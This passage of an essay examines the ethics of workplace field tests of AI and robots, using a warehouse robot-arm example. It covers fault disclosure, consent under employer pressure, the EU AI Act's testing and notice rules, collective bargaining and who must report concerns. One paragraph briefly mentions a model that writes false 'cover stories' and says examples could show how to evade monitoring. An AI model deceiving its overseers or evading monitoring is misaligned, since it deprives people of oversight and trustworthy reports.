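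A company that wants to keep its AI test secret might see this as support, but Conversable Economist reports that List wants an ethics board to approve such a study first. He also says the study should only ask people to make the kinds of choices they would make anyway, without putting them under stress or threat. A trial of a robot arm that might hit someone does not meet these conditions, whereas a comparison of two wordings for an AI-written shift reminder could. However, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) note in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* that firms' own experiments on users rarely go through an ethics review.

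The best-established experiments without consent are studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications from invented candidates. Bit by Bit's *Informed consent*, a chapter of an online textbook on social research, counts at least 117 such studies in 17 countries. It lists four features that together justify them: they do little harm to the employers, the social benefit is great, other methods are weak, and people already expect some deception in job applications. A secret trial on a company's own staff would often lack several of these features, because much of the benefit goes to the company and staff do not normally expect their employer to deceive them.

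When researchers must withhold information from participants, Bit by Bit recommends debriefing them afterwards. That may be enough for the shift reminders, but it is too late for a current concern about a robot arm, because the picker may already have a broken wrist.

### Unconfirmed worries cause needless alarm

A false alarm can do more than take up time with a briefing, because frightened workers may switch to something more dangerous. For example, the arm might have taken over lifting heavy boxes. If the pickers hear about the three movements and go back to lifting by hand, some may hurt their backs.

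This can reverse the earlier calculation, in which a warning that cost $3,000 prevented $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose that lifting by hand gives each of the 40 pickers a 1 per cent chance of a back injury that costs $20,000. That adds $8,000 to the expected cost of the warning, bringing it to $11,000, which is more than the $10,000 of harm it prevents.

The objection is therefore sound within limits, but its strength depends on the wording and timing of what workers are told. The test lead could tell the pickers to keep using the arm from behind the yellow line, or could switch it off and postpone the heavy boxes until someone has checked it. The higher threshold for telling all participants, with its deadline, already takes needless alarm into account. The objection does not apply to known faults, because they have been confirmed. It also does not justify silence when someone asks directly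 whether anything is wrong. If the pickers later discover that the company knew about the movements and denied it, they will have less reason to believe its next reassurance.

### Details may be confidential or a security risk

A vendor may not want its customers' staff to know how its product works, and some faults become more dangerous as more people hear about them. Suppose a company is testing an office chatbot that reveals colleagues' salaries when someone types a certain phrase. If the company sends the phrase to everyone, a rare leak will become common.

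Usually the company can describe the behaviour and the precaution without giving the cause. It can tell staff that the chatbot may expose personal data and that they should not enter any until further notice. It can warn the pickers about sudden movements without disclosing the vendor's code. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a technical explanation but a poor reason to withhold a warning, though it may justify a delay of a day or two while the vendor closes a security hole.

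The distinction is harder to draw inside an AI company. An engineer who supervises a model that writes false "cover stories" may need examples to recognise the next one, but those examples may also show how to evade the company's monitoring. In that case, the company could share the details only with the people who supervise the model and give everyone else a general warning.

Workers' representatives can help where the company cannot tell everyone everything. When asking people for consent would itself put them at risk, Bit by Bit suggests asking groups that represent them. In the airline study, the pilots' unions and the British aviation regulator reviewed and approved the aims and materials. A union representative who has promised confidentiality could likewise read the vendor's fault reports and check that the warning to the pickers leaves out nothing important.

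### Workers would meet the same system untested in a rollout

The company could have installed the arm everywhere without a trial, and the pickers would then have faced the same machine, perhaps with no special notice. It seems unfair to require a company that tests first to tell its workers more than one that doesn't. The trial arguably adds nothing to the risk the workers would have faced anyway, which would weaken premise 1.

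Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants on how people judge such cases. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. In one version, the director had the precautions printed on the doctors' badges, and in another the director put up posters. In a third, the director ran an experiment that assigned patients at random to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74.

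In a scenario about self-driving cars, 28 per cent objected to an experiment comparing two designs, while 11.5 and 19 per cent objected to the designs themselves. The researchers also sorted participants' written reasons in four of the experiments. Of the people who judged an experiment, 18 per cent complained that those affected had not consented or received notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who judged a policy that the director or doctor simply imposed made this complaint, although nobody had mentioned consent there either. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect such objections may skip experiments or run them in secret.

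Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) give an example in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30 per cent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the option that each person likes least. They estimated this for seven of the scenarios by pairing ratings from different people, because each participant had rated only one option. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable options 3.44. In the other two scenarios, they thought the descriptions gave people other reasons to object to the experiment. In six studies of their own for *Critical Condition*, the same researchers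 found that people accepted a company's experiment, even without consent, when they accepted every policy in it.

Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, argued that the effect is not general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that null results from studies with a different design could not show this.

People's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked people in Germany about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 per cent thought an experiment was the morally best way to run it. In another group, each person's choice had a real chance of deciding what happened to 200 households, and 72 per cent chose the experiment. These participants might later earn money by predicting the results, so they stood to gain from the information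 while other people would bear the consequences, much like the sponsor of an AI field test.

Whatever people feel about experiments, a company can treat tests and rollouts alike without staying silent, by telling workers about known faults in both. The argument from risk applies whether or not the company calls something a test. Hosseini and colleagues would agree, since they think a rollout can be an experiment too.

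The comparison with a rollout also leaves out what a company learns from testing. Before the trial, perhaps nobody knew that the arm could move suddenly. Once the technician has seen it happen three times, the company has information that could protect the pickers, and it can't justify withholding that information by pointing to a rollout in which it would have known nothing. Meyer and colleagues defend only comparisons between options that are unobjectionable and not clearly better or worse than each other, which rules out an arm with an unexplained fault.

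The objection does show that harmless comparisons don't each need a special announcement. If two teams use different versions of a scheduling tool that the company already considers acceptable, telling them they are in an experiment would give them little information they could use. A general statement that the company regularly compares versions of its tools, with an address for questions, would be enough.

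### Wages already pay for risk

When workers can choose between jobs, employers have to pay more to fill the dangerous ones. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. Someone who accepts the higher wage has accepted the risk, so the employer seems to owe no further warning. Anyone who raises this objection accepts that the workers are at risk and do not know the details, but challenges the moral principle behind the argument.

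But people can only ask for extra pay for a risk they know about. In the warehouse, the expected cost of $20,000 comes to $500 for each of the 40 pickers, but a picker who has never heard of the three movements has no reason to ask for it. The pickers' wages may reflect the ordinary hazards of warehouse work, such as back injuries and forklift accidents, but the company and the pickers agreed on those wages before anyone had seen the arm move. The objection works better for a test driver who takes the job knowing that the car is experimental and that its brakes sometimes respond late, though even that driver hasn't agreed to a steering fault that the engineers find in week five.

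Hosseini and colleagues recommend that employers plan how to compensate workers for harm before they introduce a technology. Such a plan is a sensible addition to a warning but cannot replace it. Even if the company had paid each picker $500 in advance, a warning would still make sense as long as the harm it prevented outweighed its drawbacks.

The warehouse company's promised raise does not compensate the pickers for danger either, because they would probably lose the raise if the arm injured one of them.

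## Whether an employee can freely agree or refuse

A warehouse picker may know how a robot arm works and what its risks are, but still have no say in whether to work beside it. People often use "consent" loosely for several things a company can offer workers in a test. Workers are informed if someone has told them about the test and its risks. They are consulted if the company asks for their opinion, or their representatives', before it decides. They consent if they agree to take part when they could have refused, and they can withdraw if they can leave the test later without being worse off.

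In the warehouse trial, a picker could have any one of these without the others:

- Informed: the company explains the trial, the known faults and the three fast movements. Nobody asks for the pickers' views, and anyone who won't work near the arm has to go home without pay.
- Consulted: the company asks the pickers where the arm should stand and takes their advice. It does not mention that the sensors can miss a crouching person, and everyone has to take part.
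- Consenting: each picker can sign up or work in another aisle. The form lists no faults, and those who sign are committed for twelve weeks.
- Able to withdraw: the company sends pickers to the arm without any explanation, but they can move to another aisle at any time on the same pay.

Informed consent, as medical researchers use the term, combines information, free agreement and the ability to withdraw without penalty. It does not include consultation. A patient who joins a drug trial, for example, has no say in its design. Warehouse pickers may mind this more than patients do. They might rather have a robot arm slowed down than choose between working near a fast one and moving to a different aisle.

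Consent given before a test cannot cover a problem that someone discovers in week five. Telling the pickers promptly about concerns and giving them a real chance to leave therefore protects them better than a consent form signed on the first day.

### What a signature shows

Suppose a picker's share of the expected injury cost is $500, as in the earlier example. The picker thinks refusing would bring a 5 per cent chance of losing the job and $15,000 in earnings. The expected cost of refusing is therefore 0.05 × $15,000 = $750, which is more than $500, so the picker signs despite preferring to stay away from the arm. The company cannot tell this signature from that of a colleague who thinks the arm is safe.

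With these invented figures, the picker will sign if he or she thinks the chance of dismissal is above about 3.3 per cent. The company may not intend to dismiss anyone, but the picker acts on what he or she believes. If a credible promise lowers the perceived chance to 1 per cent, the expected cost of refusing is only $150 and the picker can say no. An engineer at an AI company who could quickly find another job can also refuse. If dismissal would cost that engineer $3,000, even a 5 per cent chance of it has an expected cost of only $150.

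### A study of consent at work

Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, examined how this kind of pressure affects consent. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research. They recruited 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, including researchers, designers, software developers and people with experience of union organising. Participants met online in six focus groups of about 90 minutes each, though one became an interview with one person because the others had cancelled or rescheduled.

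The groups discussed Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from employees' work computers and a wearable sensor and gives them insights into their wellbeing. Nobody has to use it, but managers encourage it. The researchers asked participants to judge such technology by five conditions for consent, known as FRIES, from the sexual health organisation Planned Parenthood. The table applies these conditions to the warehouse.

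| Condition | Meaning | In the warehouse trial |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Nobody pressures or manipulates the person | A picker who refuses keeps the same pay, hours and prospects |
| Reversible | The person can change his or her mind at any time | Leaving in week five is as easy as refusing in week one |
| Informed | The person understands what he or she is agreeing to | The picker knows about the faults and the three movements |
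| Enthusiastic | The person actively wants to take part | The picker likes the idea of working with the arm |
| Specific | Agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to another | A picker can work near the arm without agreeing to wear a sensor |

Participants thought the imbalance of power made it hard to meet the first condition, however good the form was. Some described consent at work as something employers expect. Others thought people would agree to avoid disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. They also pointed out that employees depend on their employer for their income and, in the United States, often for their health insurance. One participant suggested that Amazon's warehouse workers had probably agreed in writing to wear a wristband, but that anyone who refused would not work there.

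The researchers then showed the groups sketches of possible remedies. One showed a clearer consent screen with a separate choice for each kind of data. Participants saw improvements in it, but one still felt her agreement was assumed. Another sketch showed a conversation with the employee's manager and one of the app's developers. A participant who had organised for a union said that attending would mean outing yourself as someone with concerns, and saw no reason to trust the manager's answers. Participants suggested having several workers attend together, or replacing the manager with a mentor who did not supervise them. One participant thought managers should not even know who had signed up.

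They disagreed about whether consent must be enthusiastic. Some said they often accept a service they have doubts about because they want what it offers. This seems reasonable at work too, since employers don't expect warehouse pickers to be enthusiastic about forklifts. A company could drop the enthusiasm condition and still take the other four seriously.

Chowdhary and colleagues found reasons why consent at work can fail, but their study was too small to show how often it does. They recruited participants through mailing lists and personal contacts, and the app was hypothetical. None of the participants worked in a warehouse, so the remark about Amazon is an outsider's guess. The participants worried mainly about privacy, whereas the pickers worry mainly about injury. But pickers depend on their wages at least as much as designers do, and probably have fewer other jobs to choose from.

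### How research ethics treats employees

University ethics boards assume that employees may find it hard to refuse. Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* warns that employees tend to see their employer as an authority they must defer to. It distinguishes coercion, such as telling someone they may lose benefits if they refuse, from undue influence, which can be as subtle as the pressure people feel when everyone else in their department is taking part. Promising a raise to the whole warehouse could exert undue influence.

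According to Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025), coercion need not be intentional. An employee may believe, for instance, that taking part will help in the next performance review. The university allows such studies if researchers add safeguards:

- Someone with no authority over the staff does the recruiting.
- Researchers put up a notice instead of asking people one by one.
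- Colleagues and managers do not find out who took part.
- Researchers also recruit employees of other firms.
- Researchers explain which activities are optional and which are part of the job anyway.

Several of these would not work in the warehouse, because everyone can see who is standing next to the arm and the company cannot test its own site on another firm's staff. But the distinction between optional and compulsory activities is useful. The company could run the trial without filming a particular picker or fitting them with a motion sensor, so it can ask for consent to these and accept a refusal. If working near the arm is compulsory, the company should say so and make the area safe, rather than present the work as a choice by having pickers sign a form they cannot refuse.

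Most company tests fall outside the rules behind this guidance. The US Common Rule applies mainly to federally supported research, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The warehouse company is paying for its own trial and only wants to know whether to buy the arm. Research rules might apply if a university joined the trial to publish the findings. They might also apply if a hospital were testing a medical device, because the FDA has its own rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates.

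The pickers would face the same danger whether or not anyone planned to publish. There is still a practical case for the exemption, since companies could hardly take every new scanner or shift plan to an ethics board, and employers already have duties under workplace safety law. But those duties mainly concern injury and illness, and an employer can fulfil them without letting workers choose whether to take part.

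### Which tests need consent under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires informed consent for some tests even if they have no academic purpose. The system must first count as high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including selecting job applicants, assigning tasks based on people's behaviour, and monitoring and evaluating workers. Annex I lists product laws, and AI in a product covered by one of them can be high-risk if its failure would endanger people and the product needs an outside safety assessment. An ordinary office chatbot usually falls under neither annex.

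Article 60 covers real-world tests that a provider runs, alone or with an employer, before a system goes on the market or into service. It originally applied only to systems listed in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended the article to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also moved machinery to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, so a warehouse robot now falls largely outside it.

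A new provision, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 60a*, lets each member state allow real-world tests of Section B products under a national framework, which must include the Act's rules on consent and withdrawal. The provider must agree a test plan with the authority, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Whether the pickers have a right under the Act to refuse therefore depends on the country they work in and on whether the arm is high-risk.

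#### What the workers agree to

Article 61 requires consent to be "freely-given", and the provider must record it with a date and give the participant a copy. Under the text in Holistic AI's *Article 61*, people must first be told about the test's aims, duration and possible inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The list does not mention known faults, but the Act's definition of informed consent covers everything relevant to the decision to take part, which should include them. The article also has no equivalent of the medical rule on significant new findings.

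The Act protects "subjects", defined as people who participate in the test. A technician who operates the arm clearly participates, but a company could argue that a picker who works nearby does not. That would be a poor reading of a rule meant to protect people from the consequences of a test, since the arm can injure the picker too.

Subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any detriment, and may ask the provider to delete their personal data. On paper, this is a much stronger right than most employees have when their employer introduces a new tool, but it could be hard to enforce. If a picker withdraws and gets worse shifts two months later, the company can say the change was due to ordinary scheduling.

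The Act also requires appropriate protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but it does not mention people who depend on the tester for their wages. *Recital 141*, in the Act's preamble, notes that consent to a test is separate from consent to the processing of personal data. European privacy regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer processing their data. The same doubt applies to consent to a test, and Article 61 does little to address it beyond stating that people must not be disadvantaged for refusing.

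#### When the provider must suspend a test

If a serious incident occurs during an Article 60 test, the provider must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If it doesn't reduce the danger immediately, it must suspend the test until it has, or end the test. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Three unexplained movements that hurt nobody would not qualify.

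Employers that use a high-risk system outside such a test must act earlier. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that has reason to think the system may present a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, even if no one has been injured. This is the better rule for a trial too, because people know least about a system while they are still testing it.

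#### Notice before use at work

Many workplace pilots involve products that are already on sale, so Article 60 does not apply. Article 26(7) may apply instead. It requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that they will be subject to it. It does not require the employer to list the system's faults, ask for opinions or let anyone refuse.

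The two sets of rules also start at different times. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*, Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 61 began to apply on the same day. The July amendment postponed Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so a company might argue that the testing rules don't cover any systems yet. That argument looks weak for the uses in Annex III, because Article 60 refers to Annex III directly.

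| Field test in the EU | What the AI Act gives workers | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests unreleased software that scores or monitors staff | Consent and withdrawal, if they are subjects of a test under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 |
| An employer pilots similar software that is already on sale | Notice under Article 26(7) | 2 December 2027 |
| A hospital pilots a high-risk medical device that is already on sale | Notice under Article 26(7) | 2 August 2028 |
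| A manufacturer tests a high-risk robot arm or self-driving car | Consent and withdrawal, if the country has adopted a framework for such tests | Depends on the country |
| An office tries out an ordinary chatbot | No right to notice or consent under these articles | None |
| Engineers use an unreleased model to write code | Usually no right to notice or consent under these articles | None |

If a high-risk product was on the market before the relevant date, the new duties, including notice to workers, apply only once its design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An employer could therefore start a pilot in 2028 with an unchanged product from 2027 without having to notify its staff under Article 26(7). Frequent updates to AI software will probably limit this exception, though people may disagree about which updates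 are significant.

The last row of the table leaves out many tests inside AI companies. The Act's exemption for research and pre-release testing does not extend to real-world tests, but Article 60 covers these only for high-risk systems. Writing code is not normally a high-risk use, though using the same model to rate engineers' performance would be.

### Agreeing as a group

Workers can also negotiate collectively about a test. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that the AI Act preserves existing duties to inform and consult workers, and that Article 26(7) is meant to cover cases where those duties do not apply. As amended in 2026, the Act still allows national laws and collective agreements that favour workers more. A union could therefore negotiate a right to refuse, or a duty to report new faults, even for a chatbot that the Act hardly regulates.

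The oldest of these routes may be the most useful for the robot arm. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of planning and introducing new technologies. This duty applies whether or not the AI Act classes the arm as high-risk. Before the trial, a safety representative chosen by the workers could ask how fast the arm can move and what happens if a sensor fails.

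In many European countries, employees also elect a works council, which represents all staff at a company or site, whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers vary by country. A German employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A French employer has to wait for the council's opinion but can reject it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was piloting until this consultation was complete. The court regarded the pilot as a first stage of implementation, not as a mere experiment.

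That ruling is important for field tests because a company may want to try a tool first and consult later, when it has results to discuss. A council can say little about a tool nobody has used on the site, but by the end of a pilot, the company may have signed contracts and changed people's jobs. It would be better to consult twice, first about the conditions of the test and then about adoption.

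The changes of 2026 create two opportunities for this kind of negotiation. Each country that adopts a framework for testing robots or vehicles will have to decide how to oversee the tests, and unions can ask it to include consultation. GXO and Apptronik also have to agree on success targets before they expand their Apollo trials in 2027. A workers' representative in those talks could propose a limit on near misses alongside the productivity targets.

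Group negotiation also avoids some of the problems that Chowdhary and colleagues found. A representative can raise a worry without revealing whose it is. In one participant's opinion, works councils in Europe effectively prevent the misuse of employees' data. Another thought it unfair and exhausting to expect employees to educate their colleagues about their rights. Representatives need paid time and access to experts so that this work doesn't become an extra burden on them.

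### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Suppose the pickers' union holds a vote on the trial, and 31 of the 40 pickers are in favour. The six who spend most of the day within reach of the arm all vote against the trial. The other 34 only walk past the arm. The majority would be accepting a danger that falls mainly on other people, perhaps in return for a raise that everyone receives. In medical research, a vote by other patients cannot enrol someone in a drug trial, and it is hard to see why a vote by colleagues should have more force.

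Defenders of collective agreements can reply that asking each worker individually is hardly better. If the company did that, all six pickers might sign because they feared for their jobs. The union can at least demand a slower arm, a fence or an independent inspection, which no single picker is likely to obtain. A picker who refuses alone can escape the danger only by going somewhere else, and whoever takes that place faces the same arm.

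This reply is right that individual consent is weak, but that does not show that a vote can replace it. If the six pickers' signatures would have meant little because they could not safely refuse, outvoting them does not make refusal any safer. The union can instead bargain for a real right to refuse. The agreement could let any picker move to another aisle on the same pay, without giving a reason, by asking the safety representative instead of a supervisor. If this lowered the perceived chance of dismissal from 5 to 1 per cent, the risk would be low enough for the picker in the earlier example to refuse.

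If everyone near the arm leaves, the company could try to keep the trial running by offering their places to volunteers from the rest of the warehouse. If nobody wants the places on those terms, the sponsor will know that workers are unwilling to work near the arm, which it would not have found out from signed consent forms.

Some tests do not allow individual exceptions. Software that plans every shift in the warehouse cannot easily leave out nine people who dislike it, because their shifts affect everyone else's. Someone has to be overruled, and a vote after proper consultation is fairer than a decision by the sponsor alone if the likely harm is small and reversible. But the company has to reduce any serious physical danger first, whatever the vote, because an employer's duty to keep people safe does not depend on their agreement. A picker's separate right to leave dangerous work should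 not depend on a vote either.

Many workers, including most private-sector employees in the United States, have no union or works council. A company can still let the people in a test choose someone to speak for them, but that person will usually depend on the same employer for a living. In a team of five, a frank conversation may work just as well, as long as the manager can name other work for anyone who refuses.

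## Who has to raise the concern

A picker who refuses to work near the robot arm gets out of danger, but the other 39 may never learn why. Someone still has to tell the people running the trial about the three fast movements. That duty could reasonably fall to any of four people: the technician, who saw the movements; the test lead, who runs the trial; the safety officer, who looks after the site; or the sponsor, who wants the arm.

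### Permission to speak and a duty to speak

Employees who have permission to raise a concern do nothing wrong by speaking, but staying silent is wrong only if they have a duty to speak. If a manager tells staff that they can always raise concerns, a technician who never does so has broken no rule, because the manager has only given permission.

The philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for each in *Business Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1982. He was concerned with the hardest case, in which an employee goes public about a danger. In his view this is permissible under three conditions:

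1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to his or her immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, if necessary up to the board.

Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
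5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

A technician who called a newspaper on the day of the three movements would fail several of these conditions, because they would have told nobody at work and would have no documents. But De George thinks employees should report a serious danger to their superior in any case. He requires convincing evidence only for the duty to go public, so lacking it does not excuse the technician from telling the test lead.

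The main criticism is that the last two conditions make the duty too easy to escape. The philosopher Gene James argued that someone who suspects a serious danger but lacks proof may have a duty to look for proof. The fifth condition also means that fewer employees have a duty to speak when a company or the public is less likely to listen, which is an odd result. De George's defenders can reply that nobody has to ruin their career for a warning that will change nothing. That is a fair reply about going public, but a weak one when speaking up means a two-minute conversation with the test lead.

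Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected to the whole approach because whistleblowers often reveal harm that has already happened and seldom prevent much. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that people must speak if their own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. This explains why an engineer who wrote the arm's software has a stronger duty than a visitor who saw the arm move. But it fits most concerns in field tests badly, because an unexplained movement may involve no wrongdoing.

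### What professional codes require

The codes of computing and engineering bodies require more than De George does. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Members must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. Members should assess the situation before reporting, because careless reports can do harm. For machine learning, the code calls for extraordinary care in finding risks and frequent reassessment of any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict.

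The US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. The code of the IEEE, an international body for electrical and electronic engineers, requires prompt disclosure of factors that might endanger the public or the environment.

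None of these rules requires documents that would convince an outsider, or a good chance of success, before the duty applies. The ACM code's threshold of "any signs" is close to the low threshold for telling a test lead, since three unexplained movements are certainly a sign. But the codes cover few of the people in a typical test. The pickers belong to neither profession, and the technician may not either. A software engineer who ignores the ACM code can lose ACM membership, which is optional. Licensed engineers have more to lose, but most people who build AI systems do not need a licence.

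### Four answers

| Who has the duty | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever notices | Has the evidence first | May leave it to someone else |
| Test lead | Can change or stop the test | Depends on others for information and has a schedule to keep |
| Safety officer | Has the time and training to look for hazards | May lack knowledge of the AI or power over the test |
| Sponsor | Chose to expose people to the risk and can pay to reduce it | Hears last and gains if the test succeeds |

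**Whoever notices** the problem is the natural starting point, because nobody can report what they do not know. The technician can describe how far the arm swung and what it was carrying, details that will be harder to recover in a week. But a company can misuse this answer by spending less on finding faults itself and blaming the pickers for any they miss. This answer also works only if the company has briefed the pickers.

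The **test lead** has the power that the technician lacks. A duty on the lead alone has to include asking others for concerns, not just passing on what they happen to mention. A lead who ends every shift by asking "Did the arm do anything you didn't expect?" will hear more than one who waits for reports.

A **safety officer** can be an effective critic or a critic in name only. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from past disasters, describes the paradox of an "official dissident". In experiments on teams, an appointed devil's advocate has little effect if the dissent is insincere or the others regard it as a formality. The review concludes that a critic needs independence, information, protection and influence over decisions. In a warehouse, appointing a safety officer may also lead pickers to stop watching for hazards because they see it as the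 officer's job.

The **sponsor** has the strongest moral connection to the risk, having chosen to impose it for a benefit. Sponsors can also change things no one else can, such as the budget or the deadline. But they are furthest from the people who notice problems, and they have the most reason to doubt bad news. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. A rule about who must speak would not have been enough, because the people responsible for noticing the problem had noticed it.

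### Why "everyone is responsible" can fail

A company might avoid choosing who must raise concerns by making safety everyone's responsibility. But a group can be less likely to act than one person alone.

Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while the researchers fed smoke through a wall vent. The researchers watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone left to report the smoke.

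| People in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75 per cent) |
| Three students who did not know about the experiment | 3 of 8 groups (38 per cent) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10 per cent) |

If each of three students had been as likely to report as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. The actual figure was 38 per cent, even though a fire would have endangered the students themselves.

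Afterwards, students who had stayed put explained the smoke as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had seen the others sitting calmly and taken this as a sign that nothing was wrong. Pickers who see the technician carry on working after a sudden movement could draw the same conclusion, and the technician could be reassured in turn by the pickers' calm.

There were few groups, and the students were mostly strangers to each other, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a warehouse. Bystanders are also more helpful when the danger is obvious, as it is in a fight. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A robot arm that moves oddly and then works normally for a week is more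 like the smoke, because it is unclear whether there is any danger.

#### The volunteer's dilemma

People may stay silent even when they all know there is a problem. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann explained why in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose each of *n* people gains *b* if anyone speaks, and whoever speaks loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Each would rather speak than have everyone stay silent, but would most prefer that a colleague speak.

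Let *q* be the probability that any one person stays silent. Someone who speaks is sure of *b* − *c*. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people are silent too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. This gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The probability that nobody speaks is *q*ⁿ, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

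If the burden of speaking is half the benefit to each person (*c*/*b* = 0.5), the probability that no one speaks is 25 per cent for two people and about 46 per cent for ten. It approaches 50 per cent as the group grows. A person alone would always speak, because *b* is greater than *c*.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone knows about the problem, and one report is enough to solve it.
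- Everyone has the same cost and the same benefit, and cares about nothing else.
- They decide at the same time, without talking to each other.
- They all use the same probability of speaking, which is what makes the equilibrium "symmetric" and "mixed".

Most of these assumptions fail in workplaces. Pickers talk at lunch, some care about their colleagues, and a manager may ignore the first report. In laboratory games, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts, but complete silence did not become more common. The formula is therefore unreliable for predicting how often ten colleagues will all say nothing, and more useful for showing what a company can change.

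One remedy is to make speaking up easier. If *c*/*b* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability that all ten stay silent falls from 46 to about 8 per cent. A form that takes two minutes on paid time helps, as does a manager who is pleased to get it. Pay that depends on the test's success has the opposite effect, because a worker who reports a concern could lose money.

Another remedy is to make one person responsible for reporting. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always speaks and the rest rely on that person, but without a rule, nobody knows who it is. If the company gives the technician on duty the job of reporting every unexplained movement, everyone knows who must speak, and ten people no longer stay silent waiting for each other. The others should still be free to report, because the technician may be off sick or miss something.

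### Paired duties in EU law

European law already divides the work between employers and employees. Besides the duty to consult workers, the 1989 framework directive, Directive 89/391/EEC, contains these rules, which EU countries must put into national law:

| Article | Who | What the directive requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Employer | Must see that workers or their representatives receive all necessary information about health and safety risks and protective measures |
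| 13 | Worker | Must immediately report any work situation that he or she reasonably considers a serious and immediate danger, and any shortcomings in the protection arrangements |
| 8 | Worker | May leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable, without suffering any disadvantage |

Article 8 also requires the employer to warn, as soon as possible, everyone who may be exposed to a serious and imminent danger. The technician must report the movements, the employer must warn the pickers, and the pickers can leave if the danger is severe enough. Under Article 5, workers' obligations do not reduce the employer's responsibility, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that the technician forgot to report.

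The thresholds differ, though. Three movements that hurt nobody may not be a "serious and immediate danger", but they could well reveal a shortcoming in the protection arrangements, for instance if the arm swung past its yellow line. A company can require the technician to report every unexplained movement, and should not make the technician work out which phrase applies.

The directive is meant to protect people at work, so it works less well when the danger is to outsiders. Article 10 gives information to workers, not to pedestrians or customers. Article 13 does require workers to take care of other people affected by their work, but the right to leave mainly protects the worker. A test driver who gets out of a dangerous car is safe, but pedestrians are safe only if the car stays parked. If the company puts another driver in the seat, that driver also has a right to leave, but the pedestrians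 are at risk again.

### Uber's test cars in Arizona

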